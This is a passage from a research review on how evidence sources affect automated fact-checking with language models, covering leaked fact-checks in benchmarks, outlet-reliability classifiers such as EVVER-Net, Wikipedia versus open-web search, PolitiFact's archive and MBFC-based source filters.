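Leaked evidence greatly raises measured accuracy. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on PolitiFact claims from MultiFC. It was right on 59.3% of the test claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% of those without. The two groups contain different claims, but a further test on identical claims confirmed the effect.

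Their hand check also indicates what a perfect filter would leave. Only 15 of the 100 false claims had any refuting evidence that was not leaked. For 35, the search had found misinformation that supported the claim. Filtering out leaked and unreliable pages would therefore remove a lot of false support, but it would seldom leave the model with anything that refutes the claim.

Sometimes an unreliable page is the best evidence against a claim. In a separate sample of 75 false claims, professional fact-checkers refuted 14 mainly by tracing them to a source that was not credible, such as a satirical article. Filtering out satire would remove the evidence that a claim began as a joke.

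### Where CREDULE's labels come from

Chrysidis and colleagues tried to remove leaked and unreliable evidence with one classifier. They trained it on CREDULE, a dataset of 91,632 articles from 2016 to 2022 that they built by merging existing collections. Its classes have similar distributions of years, topics and title lengths, so the classifier cannot use these features to tell the classes apart.

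| Class | Articles | Collections used | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checked | 30,209 | MultiFC, PUBHEALTH, PolitiFact | a fact-checking site published the article |
| Credible | 31,230 | Fake News Corpus (22,245), NELA-GT (8,985) | the outlet's rating |
| Unreliable | 30,193 | NELA-GT (22,651), Getting Real About Fake News (7,542) | the outlet's rating |

In the last two classes, each article takes its outlet's label whatever it says, so an accurate football report on a conspiracy site counts as unreliable and a false story in a respected newspaper counts as credible. *Check-It* (Paschalides, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2019) makes the same objection to lists of suspect domains, which rate a site's reputation without testing whether the article is true. A classifier trained on CREDULE therefore learns to recognise the kind of outlet that published a text, which is useful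 for filtering sources but does not detect false statements.

### How a rating becomes a number

Chrysidis and colleagues also looked up each article's website on MBFC and found a rating for 92.2% of the articles. They turned the ratings for factual reporting into numbers:

| MBFC rating | Number |
|---|---|
| Satire | −3 |
| Very low | −2 |
| Low | −1 |
| Unrated domain | 0 |
| Mixed | −1, 1 or 2, for low, medium or high overall credibility |
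| Mostly factual | 2 |
| High | 3 |
| Very high | 4 |

They then rescaled the numbers to run from 0 to 1. An unrated domain scores between a site with a low rating and one with a mixed record.

The classifier, EVVER-Net, first uses a language model to convert the text into a long vector t. It attaches the domain score s as one more number and passes the result through a small neural network. In the simplest version, with one hidden layer, the calculation is

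p = softmax(W₁ · GELU(W₀ · [t; s])),

where p contains the probabilities of the three classes, W₀ and W₁ are tables of weights learned in training, GELU is a standard function that lets the network learn more than straight-line relations, and softmax makes the three outputs add up to 1. There is no fixed cut-off. A page from a poorly rated site can pass if its text looks credible enough, and a page from a good site can fail.

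| Input | Accuracy without domain score | Accuracy with domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain score alone | – | 68.5% |
| Title | 79.5% | 91.5% |
| Full article | 89.0% | 94.4% |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The domain score cuts errors on titles from 20.5% to 8.5%. It helps less with full articles, which contain more clues.

### Labels and scores from the same raters

The gain from domain scores is partly circular, because for many of CREDULE's unreliable articles MBFC supplied both the label used in the test and a strong hint to the classifier. Three-quarters of those articles come from NELA-GT, a series of yearly news collections. *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) took its reliability labels only from MBFC, and most of the 258 outlets it added were conspiracy and pseudoscience sites from MBFC's list. Gruppi, Horne and Adali (2022) again used only MBFC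 in *NELA-GT-2022*, but urged researchers to compare several raters where possible. Earlier editions also used other raters, including NewsGuard, whose labels *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) dropped after NewsGuard began to charge for access.

The overlap is incomplete because most of the credible class comes from the Fake News Corpus, whose labels follow OpenSources, a separate list of 1,001 domains. The remaining unreliable articles come from sites flagged by a browser extension called BS Detector. Agreement between MBFC and these lists is therefore informative, though any two raters would probably agree about the best-known newspapers and hoax sites.

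The 68.5% accuracy for domain scores alone fits this account. Suppose a score separated unreliable articles from the rest perfectly but could not distinguish credible news from fact-checks. A classifier using only that score would do best to label all the rest "credible", and it would be right on 67.0% of CREDULE. Chrysidis and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so other patterns of error are possible. Most likely, the score identifies unreliable outlets, while the text identifies fact-checks, which have recognisable wording.

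A filter could look up the rating of any site that MBFC has rated, so a classifier is most useful for unrated domains. For those, the accuracies without domain scores, 79.5% and 89.0%, are the better guide. Even these may be too high. Chrysidis and colleagues don't mention separating outlets when they split the articles into training and test sets, so EVVER-Net may have recognised the house style of outlets it had already seen in training.

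*RW-Post* prompts a language model to classify each domain as "reliable", "unreliable", "satire", "unsure" or "factcheck", instead of using ratings. The "unsure" class separates unknown sites from those with a mediocre record.

### Unreliable and leaked pages in existing datasets

Chrysidis and colleagues then ran EVVER-Net on the evidence in five fact-checking datasets. These don't record which websites the evidence came from, so the classifier ran without domain scores. Two of the datasets, NewsCLIPpings+ and VERITE, pair images with true or misleading captions, and their evidence comes from searches of the open web. For both, EVVER-Net's only input was the page titles.

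| Evidence | Texts | Credible | Unreliable | Fact-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings+ | 45,907 | 64.5% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| VERITE | 1,611 | 42.6% | 22.1% | 35.3% |

VERITE has more leaks because many of its captions come from fact-checks by Snopes and Reuters, and searching for a caption often returns the fact-check it came from.

About a fifth of the evidence in each dataset looks unreliable, but the classifier makes enough mistakes to change this estimate. From titles alone, it is wrong about one time in five. If it has the same error rate on these datasets and its errors fall evenly on the two wrong classes, it would label about 10% of the texts unreliable even if none were. A rough correction under these assumptions lowers the unreliable share to about 16% in NewsCLIPpings+ and 17% in VERITE, and the share of leaked evidence in NewsCLIPpings+ from 14% to about 6%.

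EVVER-Net's error rate probably varies with the type of text. It labelled 14.0% of the evidence snippets in the MOCHEG dataset unreliable, even though they come from PolitiFact and Snopes articles. The figure was 0.5% in LIAR-PLUS, which uses the passages where PolitiFact explains its rulings, and 5.6% for full articles from credible news outlets in FACTIFY.

In one published example, EVVER-Net classed the title of a Reddit post, "Time Traveling to Pompeii", as unreliable. The title had been retrieved for a truthful caption about a plaster cast of a victim of the eruption, and Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that such a title need not contain anything unreliable. These rates show that open web search brings in a fair amount of doubtful material, but they do not measure how many of the pages contained a false statement about the claim, which is what could mislead a model.

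### What filtering does to verdicts

Chrysidis and colleagues expected that removing unreliable pages would raise a fact-checker's accuracy and removing leaked pages would lower it, so the effects would partly cancel out. They left testing this to others, and nobody seems to have published such a test with EVVER-Net. This report later covers tests of other filters, including one that blocks PolitiFact and one that drops poorly rated sources.

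The closest test of the accuracy loss expected from removing leaked pages filters evidence by date. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) removed fact-checking sites from the evidence for 2,513 AVeriTeC claims, then compared the remaining evidence with a version that kept only pages they could date to the day of the claim or earlier. With the date filter, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, fell from 84.4% to 78.2%. With no evidence, it was 75.3%.

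About three-quarters of the drop in accuracy came from claims that lost all their evidence. Accuracy fell by 9.0 points on these 1,361 claims, compared with 3.1 points on the 1,152 claims that kept some. Many pages had no recoverable date, and the filter removed most of them, much as a trusted-domain list removes unrated domains, so some of the loss is unrelated to hindsight. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, 91% of the evidence met the date rule and accuracy hardly changed. Neither result supports the idea that removing unreliable pages improves accuracy, because a date rule does not take a source's reliability into account.

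A filter can also remove useful evidence without lowering accuracy, because the model may answer from memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that language models often keep their verdict after the supporting evidence is removed. Steady accuracy after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the removed pages were useless.

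Lu and Setiawan show that some of these verdicts come from what the model memorised in training. Without evidence, Qwen3-14B correctly labelled 42% of the true AVeriTeC claims that mention a name, date or similar detail, but only 13% once placeholders hid those details. It labelled the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine true with certainty, and false with equal certainty when the country and the disease were hidden. GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended before nearly all of the events, showed no such drop, so the loss of information alone does not explain it. The outcome of a new rumour is not in a model's training data, so a filter that removes all the evidence about one will probably reduce accuracy more than these benchmarks suggest.

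## Open web, Wikipedia only, or a fact-checker's archive: two studies of PolitiFact claims

Two studies gave language models a single trusted source for judging PolitiFact claims. In one, GPT-3.5 did worse with Wikipedia as its only source than with no evidence at all. In the other, GPT-4o did better with summaries from PolitiFact's own archive than with open web search. Whether the source contained the answer explains most of this apparent contradiction.

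### One model asks and another searches

*Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024), from McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, describes a fact-checker built from two models. The main model receives the claim but has no internet connection. Its prompt explains that it can search by writing "SEARCH:" and a query. A program passes the query to a second model, which searches the web and returns a summary of the results. The main model then searches again or gives its verdict. It could search up to ten times per claim but averaged between one and two searches.

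The searching model never receives the claim, so the main model has to break the claim into questions. One claim was that a comparison of oil and gas prices in June 2008 and March 2022 showed price gouging by oil companies. The main model requested the oil price in June 2008, then the price in March 2022. It concluded that high prices in both periods did not prove gouging, and labelled the claim false.

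Tian and colleagues tried two web searches. One was a ready-made service from the AI company Cohere. The other took the top ten results from DuckDuckGo and had GPT-3.5 summarise them, a setup that let the researchers block websites. For the Wikipedia test, they replaced the web search with a copy of the English Wikipedia from November 2023 and kept the rest of the system.

The claims came from LIAR-New, a dataset of PolitiFact statements from October 2021 onwards. By the paper's dates, GPT-3.5's training data ended in March 2021, so it could not have memorised PolitiFact's verdicts. The GPT-4 version in the main tests had training data up to December 2023, so it could have memorised them. Tian and colleagues reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to two, counting "half true" and better as true. Their random sample of 588 claims contained 495 false and 93 true. A program that always answered "false"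 would be right on 84% of them, but its macro F1 would be 45.7%.

### Wikipedia alone did worse than no evidence

These models are long out of date, so their scores don't indicate how well a current system would do. The differences between sources are more likely to still hold. The table gives macro F1 with 95% confidence intervals.

| Evidence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% ± 5.8 | 58.9% ± 7.7 |
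| Open web, 10 results | 60.3% ± 9.9 | 70.3% ± 8.5 |
| Open web without PolitiFact, 10 results | 60.3% ± 4.9 | 66.9% ± 6.5 |
| Open web without PolitiFact, 5 results | 58.7% ± 4.7 | 64.7% ± 4.3 |
| Open web without PolitiFact, 2 results | 56.5% ± 4.0 | 63.7% ± 3.4 |
| Wikipedia only, 10 passages | 49.9% ± 8.5 | – |
| Wikipedia only, 20 passages | 48.9% ± 3.4 | – |

With Wikipedia alone, GPT-3.5 scored about ten points lower than with the open web or with no source at all, and only a few points higher than the program that always answers "false". Dividing the Wikipedia articles differently gave 50.1%. WikiChat, a separate published system that draws on Wikipedia, scored 54.0%.

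The intervals are wide. Each comes from five runs on the same claims, so it reflects how much the model's answers vary between runs, but not how much the results would vary with a different sample of claims. The choice of claims matters because the sample had only 93 true ones, each worth about one point of recall on the "true" label.

A rough margin for the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. By that measure, the open web without PolitiFact beat Wikipedia by 11.4 points ± 6.0 when the model received 20 passages, and by 10.4 ± 9.8 when it received ten. For the third version, the margin is larger than the difference. Since all the Wikipedia systems scored lower, the open web was probably better, though the size of its lead is uncertain. It is a little less certain that Wikipedia did worse than no evidence. That gap is 10.4 points ± 6.7 with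 20 passages and 9.4 ± 10.3 with ten.

The experiment also changed the search method along with the source. DuckDuckGo is a commercial search engine, while the Wikipedia system matched passages by similarity of meaning, and poor matching can miss a useful page. Using DuckDuckGo to search only Wikipedia pages would have been a cleaner test.

Still, Wikipedia could plausibly lower accuracy here. The prompt offered only two verdicts, true and false, so a model that found no Wikipedia article about a viral post or a campaign speech could not abstain. If it treated the lack of confirmation as a sign that the claim was false, its score would fall towards 45.7%, which is roughly what happened.

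Scores for the separate labels fit this explanation. In a test with the Cohere search, GPT-4's F1 on false claims was 91.6% without search and 92.8% with it. On true claims it rose from 23.9% to 52.0%. An older GPT-4, whose training data ended before the claims were made, had an F1 of zero on the 11 true claims in a sample of 100 until it could search. Almost all the benefit of the open web came from finding pages that confirmed true claims. A source filter that removes such pages may therefore mostly worsen verdicts on true claims, which would barely change overall accuracy in a collection dominated by false ones.

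Newer systems can also lose accuracy when they read evidence. Usmanova and colleagues (2026) report that on ClimateCheck, a set of climate change claims, models given only the claim did better than the top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, which retrieved evidence. They attribute the gap to noisy evidence.

### What blocking PolitiFact cost

PolitiFact was by far the most common source when the system could use it. With the Cohere search, GPT-3.5 drew on PolitiFact 10,475 times, almost as often as on the next nine sites combined. Blocking it lowered GPT-4's score by only 3.4 points and did not lower GPT-3.5's.

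Neither result is precise enough to show that blocking PolitiFact is harmless. The margin of error on GPT-4's loss in accuracy is about 11 points, so the true loss could be zero or over ten points. Tian and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 with PolitiFact blocked in a separate comparison of summarising models, where it scored 63.5% instead of 60.3%. This 3.2-point difference between two measurements of the same set-up is about as large as the measured effect of blocking PolitiFact on GPT-4.

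Tian and colleagues write that GPT-4 without PolitiFact remains "significantly better than without search". This is also in doubt, since the gain is 8.0 points with a margin of about 10. There is firmer evidence that search helps GPT-4 in the results with Cohere, where it rose from 58.9% to 71.7%, but PolitiFact was available there. For GPT-3.5, open web search without PolitiFact added between one and four points, depending on which of two comparisons is used.

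Cutting the search results from ten to five and then to two lowered the score at each step for both models, by a total of 3.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.2 for GPT-4. These losses are again within the margins, but a real effect is more likely because both models show the same pattern. This suggests that a source filter leaving the model somewhat fewer results would lower the score by a few points, if the remaining pages come from the same search.

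Blocking PolitiFact did not block other fact-checkers such as Snopes and Check Your Fact, which were also among the ten most common sources with the Cohere search. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, removed results from every fact-checking site in their data. They let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 run up to three Google searches for each of 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each of the six ratings. Even without the fact-checking sites, search results improved accuracy significantly.

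One of their claims, from a viral image, was that Bernie Sanders "only had 3,444 votes" in Nevada in 2020. The first Google results included a Washington Post page of election results that listed 6,788 votes for him. A system does not need the fact-check when a newspaper or an official body has already published the relevant number.

### The quality of sources found without a filter

Tian and colleagues measured the reliability of the sources their system found but did not filter by it. They used a scale by Lin and colleagues (2023), who combined several expert ratings of news sites, including MBFC's, into one score between 0 and 1 for more than 11,000 domains. Lin and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the ratings that captures most of the variation they share. A high score means that several raters consider a site reliable.

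The average was between 0.76 and 0.80, depending on the model, compared with 0.87 for The New York Times, so search engines evidently returned mostly respectable sources for these claims. But the average could be this high even if a few pages were very bad, and PolitiFact's large share must have influenced it. MBFC's database contained 78% of the sources that GPT-3.5 used, but only 55% when PolitiFact was excluded. A filter based on MBFC ratings would therefore have had to apply its default rule to almost half of the sources other than PolitiFact.

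The researchers also compared claims where search had corrected the model's verdict with claims where search had made a correct verdict wrong. They hoped the quality or political leaning of the sources would explain the difference, but found no clear pattern. This evidence is weak because the averages varied little, but it doesn't support the idea that dropping low-rated sites would have improved these verdicts.

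The type of claim mattered more. Search helped most when a statement lacked written context, such as the document it referred to, and made no difference when the statement already contained enough context. It sometimes lowered the score when the missing detail was the speaker or the place, possibly because the model found pages about the wrong person or state. A source filter would keep such pages if they came from reliable outlets.

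### No single source suits every claim

The best explanation for Wikipedia's poor result comes from an older experiment. In *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2021) took one fact-checking system, trained on Wikipedia claims, and changed only the collection it searched. They tested it on six sets of claims, and the share of correct labels is shown here for four of them.

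| Claims | Wikipedia | Scientific abstracts | New York Times | Google | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (altered Wikipedia sentences) | 74% | 47% | 55% | 72% | 38% |
| SciFact (research findings) | 39% | 60% | 39% | 50% | 38% |
| Claims based on search-engine queries | 38% | 31% | 36% | 61% | 14% |
| 2016 US election debates | 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 0% |

Wikipedia was the best single source for claims written from Wikipedia and nearly useless for claims from the debates, where 1% means one claim out of 70. Google was a reasonable choice for most sets, but on research findings it scored ten points lower than scientific abstracts. A narrow source can therefore beat the open web even when no misinformation is involved, because the right passages are easier to find in a smaller collection on the right subject. Within medicine, too, Vladika and Matthes (2024) found in *Comparing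 Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* that PubMed, a database of biomedical research, worked better for specialised claims and Wikipedia for everyday health concerns.

When a collection lacked the facts, Stammbach and colleagues' system mostly answered "not enough information". It seldom confused true claims with false ones. For example, it could not settle the claim that global warming is driving polar bears towards extinction using Wikipedia, but labelled it supported when given scientific abstracts. Tian's system could not abstain, so the same gap in Wikipedia probably led it to wrong verdicts instead.

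Searching all four collections at once did little better than searching the best single collection, and sometimes did worse. On SciFact it scored 59%, against 60% for scientific abstracts alone. In one case about stem cell transplants, the system found the decisive abstract when it searched only the scientific collection. When it searched all four, less useful passages from Google replaced that abstract and the system abstained. Those passages came from medical papers, so a reliability filter would not have helped.

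The researchers also looked for a way to choose a collection without knowing the right answers. Similarity in wording between the retrieved documents and the claim did not help. The confidence of the component that picks evidence sentences was a better guide. Choosing the collection with the highest average confidence for each set of claims matched the best single source on five of six sets. Choosing separately for each claim did worse overall, partly because the system assigned too much confidence to its evidence and gave verdicts when it should have abstained.

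### PolitiFact's archive as the source

PolitiFact's own archive matches PolitiFact claims as closely as any source can. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025; published at ACL in July 2026) measured how much the archive helps models rate these claims. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024. Each model had to give PolitiFact's exact rating, from "true" through "half true" to "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer "not enough information".

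To build the archive, GPT-3.5 summarised 24,451 PolitiFact articles. A search then picked the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning to each claim, and the model received them with the claim. The number of summaries made little difference. The table shows macro F1 for some of the models, and those given summaries received six.

| Model | No evidence | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
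|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B (small model) | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Without evidence, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating on 27% of claims, less than the 31% it would have scored by always answering "false". Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did only slightly better than ordinary ones. Three of the four scored higher, by an average of 0.06, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower.

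DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from web search moderate, which understates the gain for GPT-4o. Search raised its score by 0.50, more than three-quarters of the gain from the summaries. Google's models did not improve with search, but they hardly ever cited a web page. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited one in 14 of 6,137 answers, so its result is weak evidence about the value of the open web.

The paper's headline result is that the summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center calls this a rise in accuracy, which is a different measure. Percentages also exaggerate gains from a low starting point. Llama 3.2 3B improved by 173% but still reached a macro F1 of only 0.38, while GPT-4o with web search improved by 21% and reached 0.92.

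The models that could search used the archive in addition to the open web, not as a filter on it. GPT-4o did slightly better with both than with the summaries alone. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.89 to 0.81, which suggests that open search can distract a weaker model that already has the answer. However, the search versions are separate models, so other differences from the versions without search may have contributed.

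### How much of the gain is the verdict itself

Every summary in the archive ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The summary for the claim being tested was among the top three for 96% of claims and among the top six for 98%, so the model nearly always only had to recognise the right summary and copy its rating. The high scores show that models can do this, but not that they can reach PolitiFact's conclusion themselves by weighing good evidence. Even with the verdicts available, the strongest combination, GPT-4o with search and summaries, found only 64% of the claims rated "pants on fire".

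Open web search had some of the same advantage. GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, and it may have read the article in others. DeVerna and colleagues did not block PolitiFact, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.26 to 0.76 would remain without it. The small loss that Tian and colleagues saw is a poor guide, because they asked only for true or false. News reports may show that a claim is wrong, but they seldom show whether PolitiFact would call it "mostly false", "false" or "pants on fire". The PolitiFact article states the rating, so access to it should matter much more with six labels than with two.

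*Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) comes close to a direct test, which would keep PolitiFact's evidence and delete its conclusions. Three annotators removed verdicts, hints and commentary by hand from the PolitiFact articles on 2,982 claims, which shortened the text by 18% on average. Small language models then rated each claim on a five-point scale, once from the full article and once from the edited one.

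| Model | Full article (macro F1) | Conclusions removed (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The model that gained the most from the full articles also lost the most when the conclusions were removed. People could usually still rate the claims from the remaining facts. On a sample of 200 claims, the annotators' ratings agreed well with each other's and with PolitiFact's (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). These models evidently relied more on the fact-checkers' words than on the facts.

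Larger models may rely less on the printed verdicts. Shukla and colleagues also built a system that breaks a claim into questions and answers them one by one from the article. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its score fell only from 0.45 to 0.38. For small models, most of the archive's benefit appears to come from the printed verdict. The share for strong models is unknown, because nobody seems to have repeated the test with GPT-4o or anything newer.

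The annotators also cut more from articles on false claims, about a quarter of the text compared with a tenth for true claims, probably because a debunking needs more explanation. Some of what they cut was reasoning that connects one fact to another, which a model might fairly use. The drop therefore overstates the effect of the verdict alone.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by how they reason about it. Usmanova and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that replacing retrieved passages with evidence chosen by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points on four other datasets. But both the annotators' selections and PolitiFact's archive come from people who had already investigated the claims. The experiments show how much a perfect search would improve accuracy if the answer exists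 somewhere, but they don't show that restricting a search to trusted sites would find it.

### A claim that nobody has checked

PolitiFact's archive covered 98% of claims that PolitiFact had already checked. It covers almost no new claims, except those that repeat old ones. For claims it doesn't cover, accuracy falls to what the model achieves without evidence, which was 27% for GPT-4o on six labels. Accuracy could fall further, because the archive always returns the summaries closest to the claim, and each gives a verdict on a different claim.

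When none of the summaries fits the claim, the model should abstain, as its prompt instructed. DeVerna and colleagues checked this on the few claims whose matching article was missing from the results. The models often gave a rating anyway, and when they did abstain, the matching summary was often among those provided. Some of the ratings may have been justified, since a fact-check of a similar claim can be enough. The matching article was missing for only 2% to 4% of the test claims, but a new rumour will usually have no matching article at all. A public service restricted to a vetted archive, such as the Icelandic one that Einarsson and colleagues compared with open web search, has the same problem with any question its collection doesn't cover.

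The experiment with PolitiFact blocked is closer to checking a new claim, especially for GPT-3.5, which could not have memorised the verdicts. In that experiment, the open web added little for GPT-3.5 and perhaps eight points for GPT-4. Even these results are optimistic, because the claims date from October 2021 onwards and the experiment from around 2024, so the system could read news reports, corrections and other fact-checks that did not exist when the claims first spread.

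One way to simulate checking a new claim is to ignore everything published after it. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system built on small language models, restricts its web search to pages published before the claim. This limit is hard to enforce because search engines' date filters still return later pages, according to El Lahib and colleagues (2026), whom Lu and Setiawan cite. Even with fact-checking sites excluded, Lu and Setiawan found that 19% of the AVeriTeC evidence they could date reliably was newer than the claim it concerned.

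Later evidence can change the right verdict as well as make it easier to find. In April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. In May 2021 it allowed them again, because the idea that the virus came from a laboratory had begun to attract serious attention. A system that reads today's web therefore has a different task from a fact-checker in April 2020. Restricting it to trusted domains does not change that, since reputable newspapers also publish later evidence.

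For daily use, the two studies support searching a fact-checker's archive first, then the open web if nothing in the archive matches. The archive handles repeated claims with little effort, and the open web may have evidence on the rest. Deciding whether an old fact-check covers a new claim is the difficult part, and DeVerna and colleagues found the models weakest at it. For open-web search, Lu and Setiawan leave to future work the question of whether good evidence against a false claim usually exists before the claim spreads. If it does not, a system that judges new claims will often have to abstain, whatever sources it allows.

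## Filtering by outlet ratings: how many pages are left

To check new claims, a system usually has to search the open web, and many builders use ratings of news outlets to decide which results to give the model. How much accuracy such a filter loses depends heavily on how many pages pass it. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, from June 2025, is one of the few papers to report this number. Its system combines MBFC ratings with extra credit for .edu, .gov and .org addresses. For some claims more than 86% of the links passed, and for others only 9.6%.

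### One page per query

Four language-model agents work in sequence. The first splits a claim into small parts and discards any that are opinions. For example, it splits a claim about the sumo wrestler Toyozakura Toshiaki into four statements: that he was a sumo wrestler, that he fixed matches, that his career began in 1989 and that it ended in 2011. The second writes search queries for each part, three in the main tests.

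The third agent sends each query to Google and looks up the websites of the top ten results in MBFC. A site passes if MBFC rates its factual reporting "mostly factual" or better and its political position "least biased", "left-center", "right-center" or "pro-science". The system therefore rejects an outlet that MBFC places on the left or the right, even one with a "high" rating for factual reporting. For each query, the agent opens only the highest-ranked page from a site that passes, and a model that can read very long texts picks out the relevant passages.

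The last agent labels each part "supported" or "not supported", and it uses "not supported" when the evidence is insufficient. A true statement will therefore get the wrong label if the filter removes every page that confirms it.

The researchers drew 100 claims from each of three datasets. HoVer claims combine facts from two, three or four Wikipedia articles, each called a "hop". FEVEROUS claims are based on text and tables in Wikipedia, and SciFact-Open claims are about research findings. Only 9.6% of the links for two-hop HoVer claims and 15.8% for three-hop claims passed the filter, compared with over 86% for FEVEROUS and SciFact-Open.

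With 9.6% of links passing the filter, ten search results contain about one usable link on average. If each link had the same independent chance of passing, 36% of the two-hop queries (0.904¹⁰) would leave the system with nothing to read. Running three queries for the same part of a claim would reduce that risk to about 5%. But the researchers treat a claim as true only if all its parts are, so a true claim with four parts would still have an 18% chance of losing all the evidence for at least one part. The real risk is probably higher, because similar queries return many of the same sites and a page that passes may not contain the fact.

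### Unreliable sites or unrated ones?

The researchers attribute the losses to unreliable sources, which they believe are more common in searches about complex claims. The figures fit this explanation poorly. Three-hop claims are more complex than two-hop claims, yet more of their links passed. The explanation would also require about 90% of Google's results for the two-hop claims to be unreliable, whereas Chrysidis and colleagues estimated that only about a fifth of open-web evidence was.

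More likely, most of the rejected sites had no rating. A search for a sumo wrestler's career dates will probably return sports databases and fan sites. These are harmless, but a reviewer of news outlets has little reason to rate them. Excluding PolitiFact, MBFC covered only about half of the sources that Tian and colleagues' system used for political claims, and it probably covers a smaller share of sources on sport or film.

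For unrated domains, the system falls back on a rule that favours the three address endings, sites with a long publication history and, for scientific claims, sources that appear in databases such as Google Scholar or PubMed. The researchers give no weights or cut-off for this rule, so it is unclear how many unrated sites it lets through. It would probably accept a journal and reject a commercial sports database, which could explain why SciFact-Open kept most of its links.

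FEVEROUS kept over 86% of its links, which is harder to explain because its claims, like HoVer's, come from Wikipedia and many require several steps. The search dates don't explain the difference either. To exclude later evidence, the researchers limited HoVer searches to pages from before November 2020, a cutoff between those for SciFact-Open and FEVEROUS. The fallback rule may have treated some common site, perhaps Wikipedia itself, differently in the HoVer and FEVEROUS runs. A count of rejected links by reason (poor factual rating, political position or no rating) would show the reason for the difference, but the researchers published only totals. They acknowledge that MBFC covers few international and specialist sources.

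The *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework* avoids this problem by giving unrated sites a weight of about 0.5 instead of rejecting them, so that less popular sites are not unfairly excluded. Sites with a high MBFC rating get a weight near 1, and sites with a low rating get a weight near 0. This keeps the sports database as a source, but it also keeps any new hoax site that MBFC has not yet rated.

### Does choosing sources raise accuracy?

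*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* reports no results without the filter. The closest comparison is with FOLK, an earlier system that also splits claims into logical parts but reads only the short snippets in search results. Both systems used GPT-4o mini in this comparison, and the table gives their macro F1 scores.

| Claims | Links that passed | No evidence | FOLK | Filtered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
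| HoVer, two-hop | 9.6% | 0.521 | 0.595 | 0.600 |
| HoVer, three-hop | 15.8% | 0.449 | 0.501 | 0.617 |
| HoVer, four-hop | – | 0.419 | 0.466 | 0.507 |
| FEVEROUS, numerical | over 86% | 0.465 | 0.487 | 0.548 |
| FEVEROUS, multi-hop | over 86% | 0.502 | 0.630 | 0.601 |
| FEVEROUS, text and tables | over 86% | 0.591 | 0.649 | 0.681 |
| SciFact-Open | over 86% | 0.497 | 0.737 | 0.770 |

The filtered system usually did better than FOLK, but its lead was not clearly related to the share of links that passed the filter. The samples are small, and the two systems differ in much more than the filter. The researchers count six wins in seven against all their rivals, but their results show five, because another search-based system scored 0.553 on the numerical claims. According to *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025), FOLK searches only Wikipedia, so the comparison with FOLK would be between a broad filter and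 a very narrow one.

A separate test suggests that the number of pages matters. When the system wrote three queries instead of one for each part of a claim, and so could read up to three pages, its score rose from 0.472 to 0.600 on two-hop HoVer claims and from 0.462 to 0.770 on SciFact-Open. Some of the gain may come from the variety of the queries. With five queries, the two-hop score fell to 0.538. Still, a system that reads one page per query misses a lot of evidence that passed its filter.

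Zhuang tested PASS-FC with and without source selection. Before each search, a language model proposes a short list of credible sites for that claim, and the query directs Google to them. For a claim about Universal Studios in Singapore, the model kept an official tourism portal and dropped Reddit. Because the selection happens during the search, Google can fill the ten results with pages from the chosen sites.

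Without this step, average macro F1 over five test sets fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with GPT-4o mini. Most of the loss came from two sets: SciFact-Open, where the score fell by 3.7 points (about seven of its 191 claims), and FacTool-QA, a set of general-knowledge claims, where it fell by 2.1 points. On the other three, it fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is too small to mean much. When Zhuang repeated the main experiment on one of these sets two months later with the same system, accuracy moved by up to half a point.

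Zhuang attributes the gain on SciFact-Open to the model's choice of peer-reviewed and government sites. Selection may therefore have helped mainly by finding specialist sources. Similarly, Stammbach and colleagues' system judged research claims better from scientific abstracts than from Google results. AVeriTeC, which uses real-world claims, is a better test of whether selection protects against misinformation, and selection added only 0.6 points there. However, both versions of the system already blocked a list of fake news sites that comes with the dataset, which removed some of the worst pages before selection began.

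### How the raters work, and who objects

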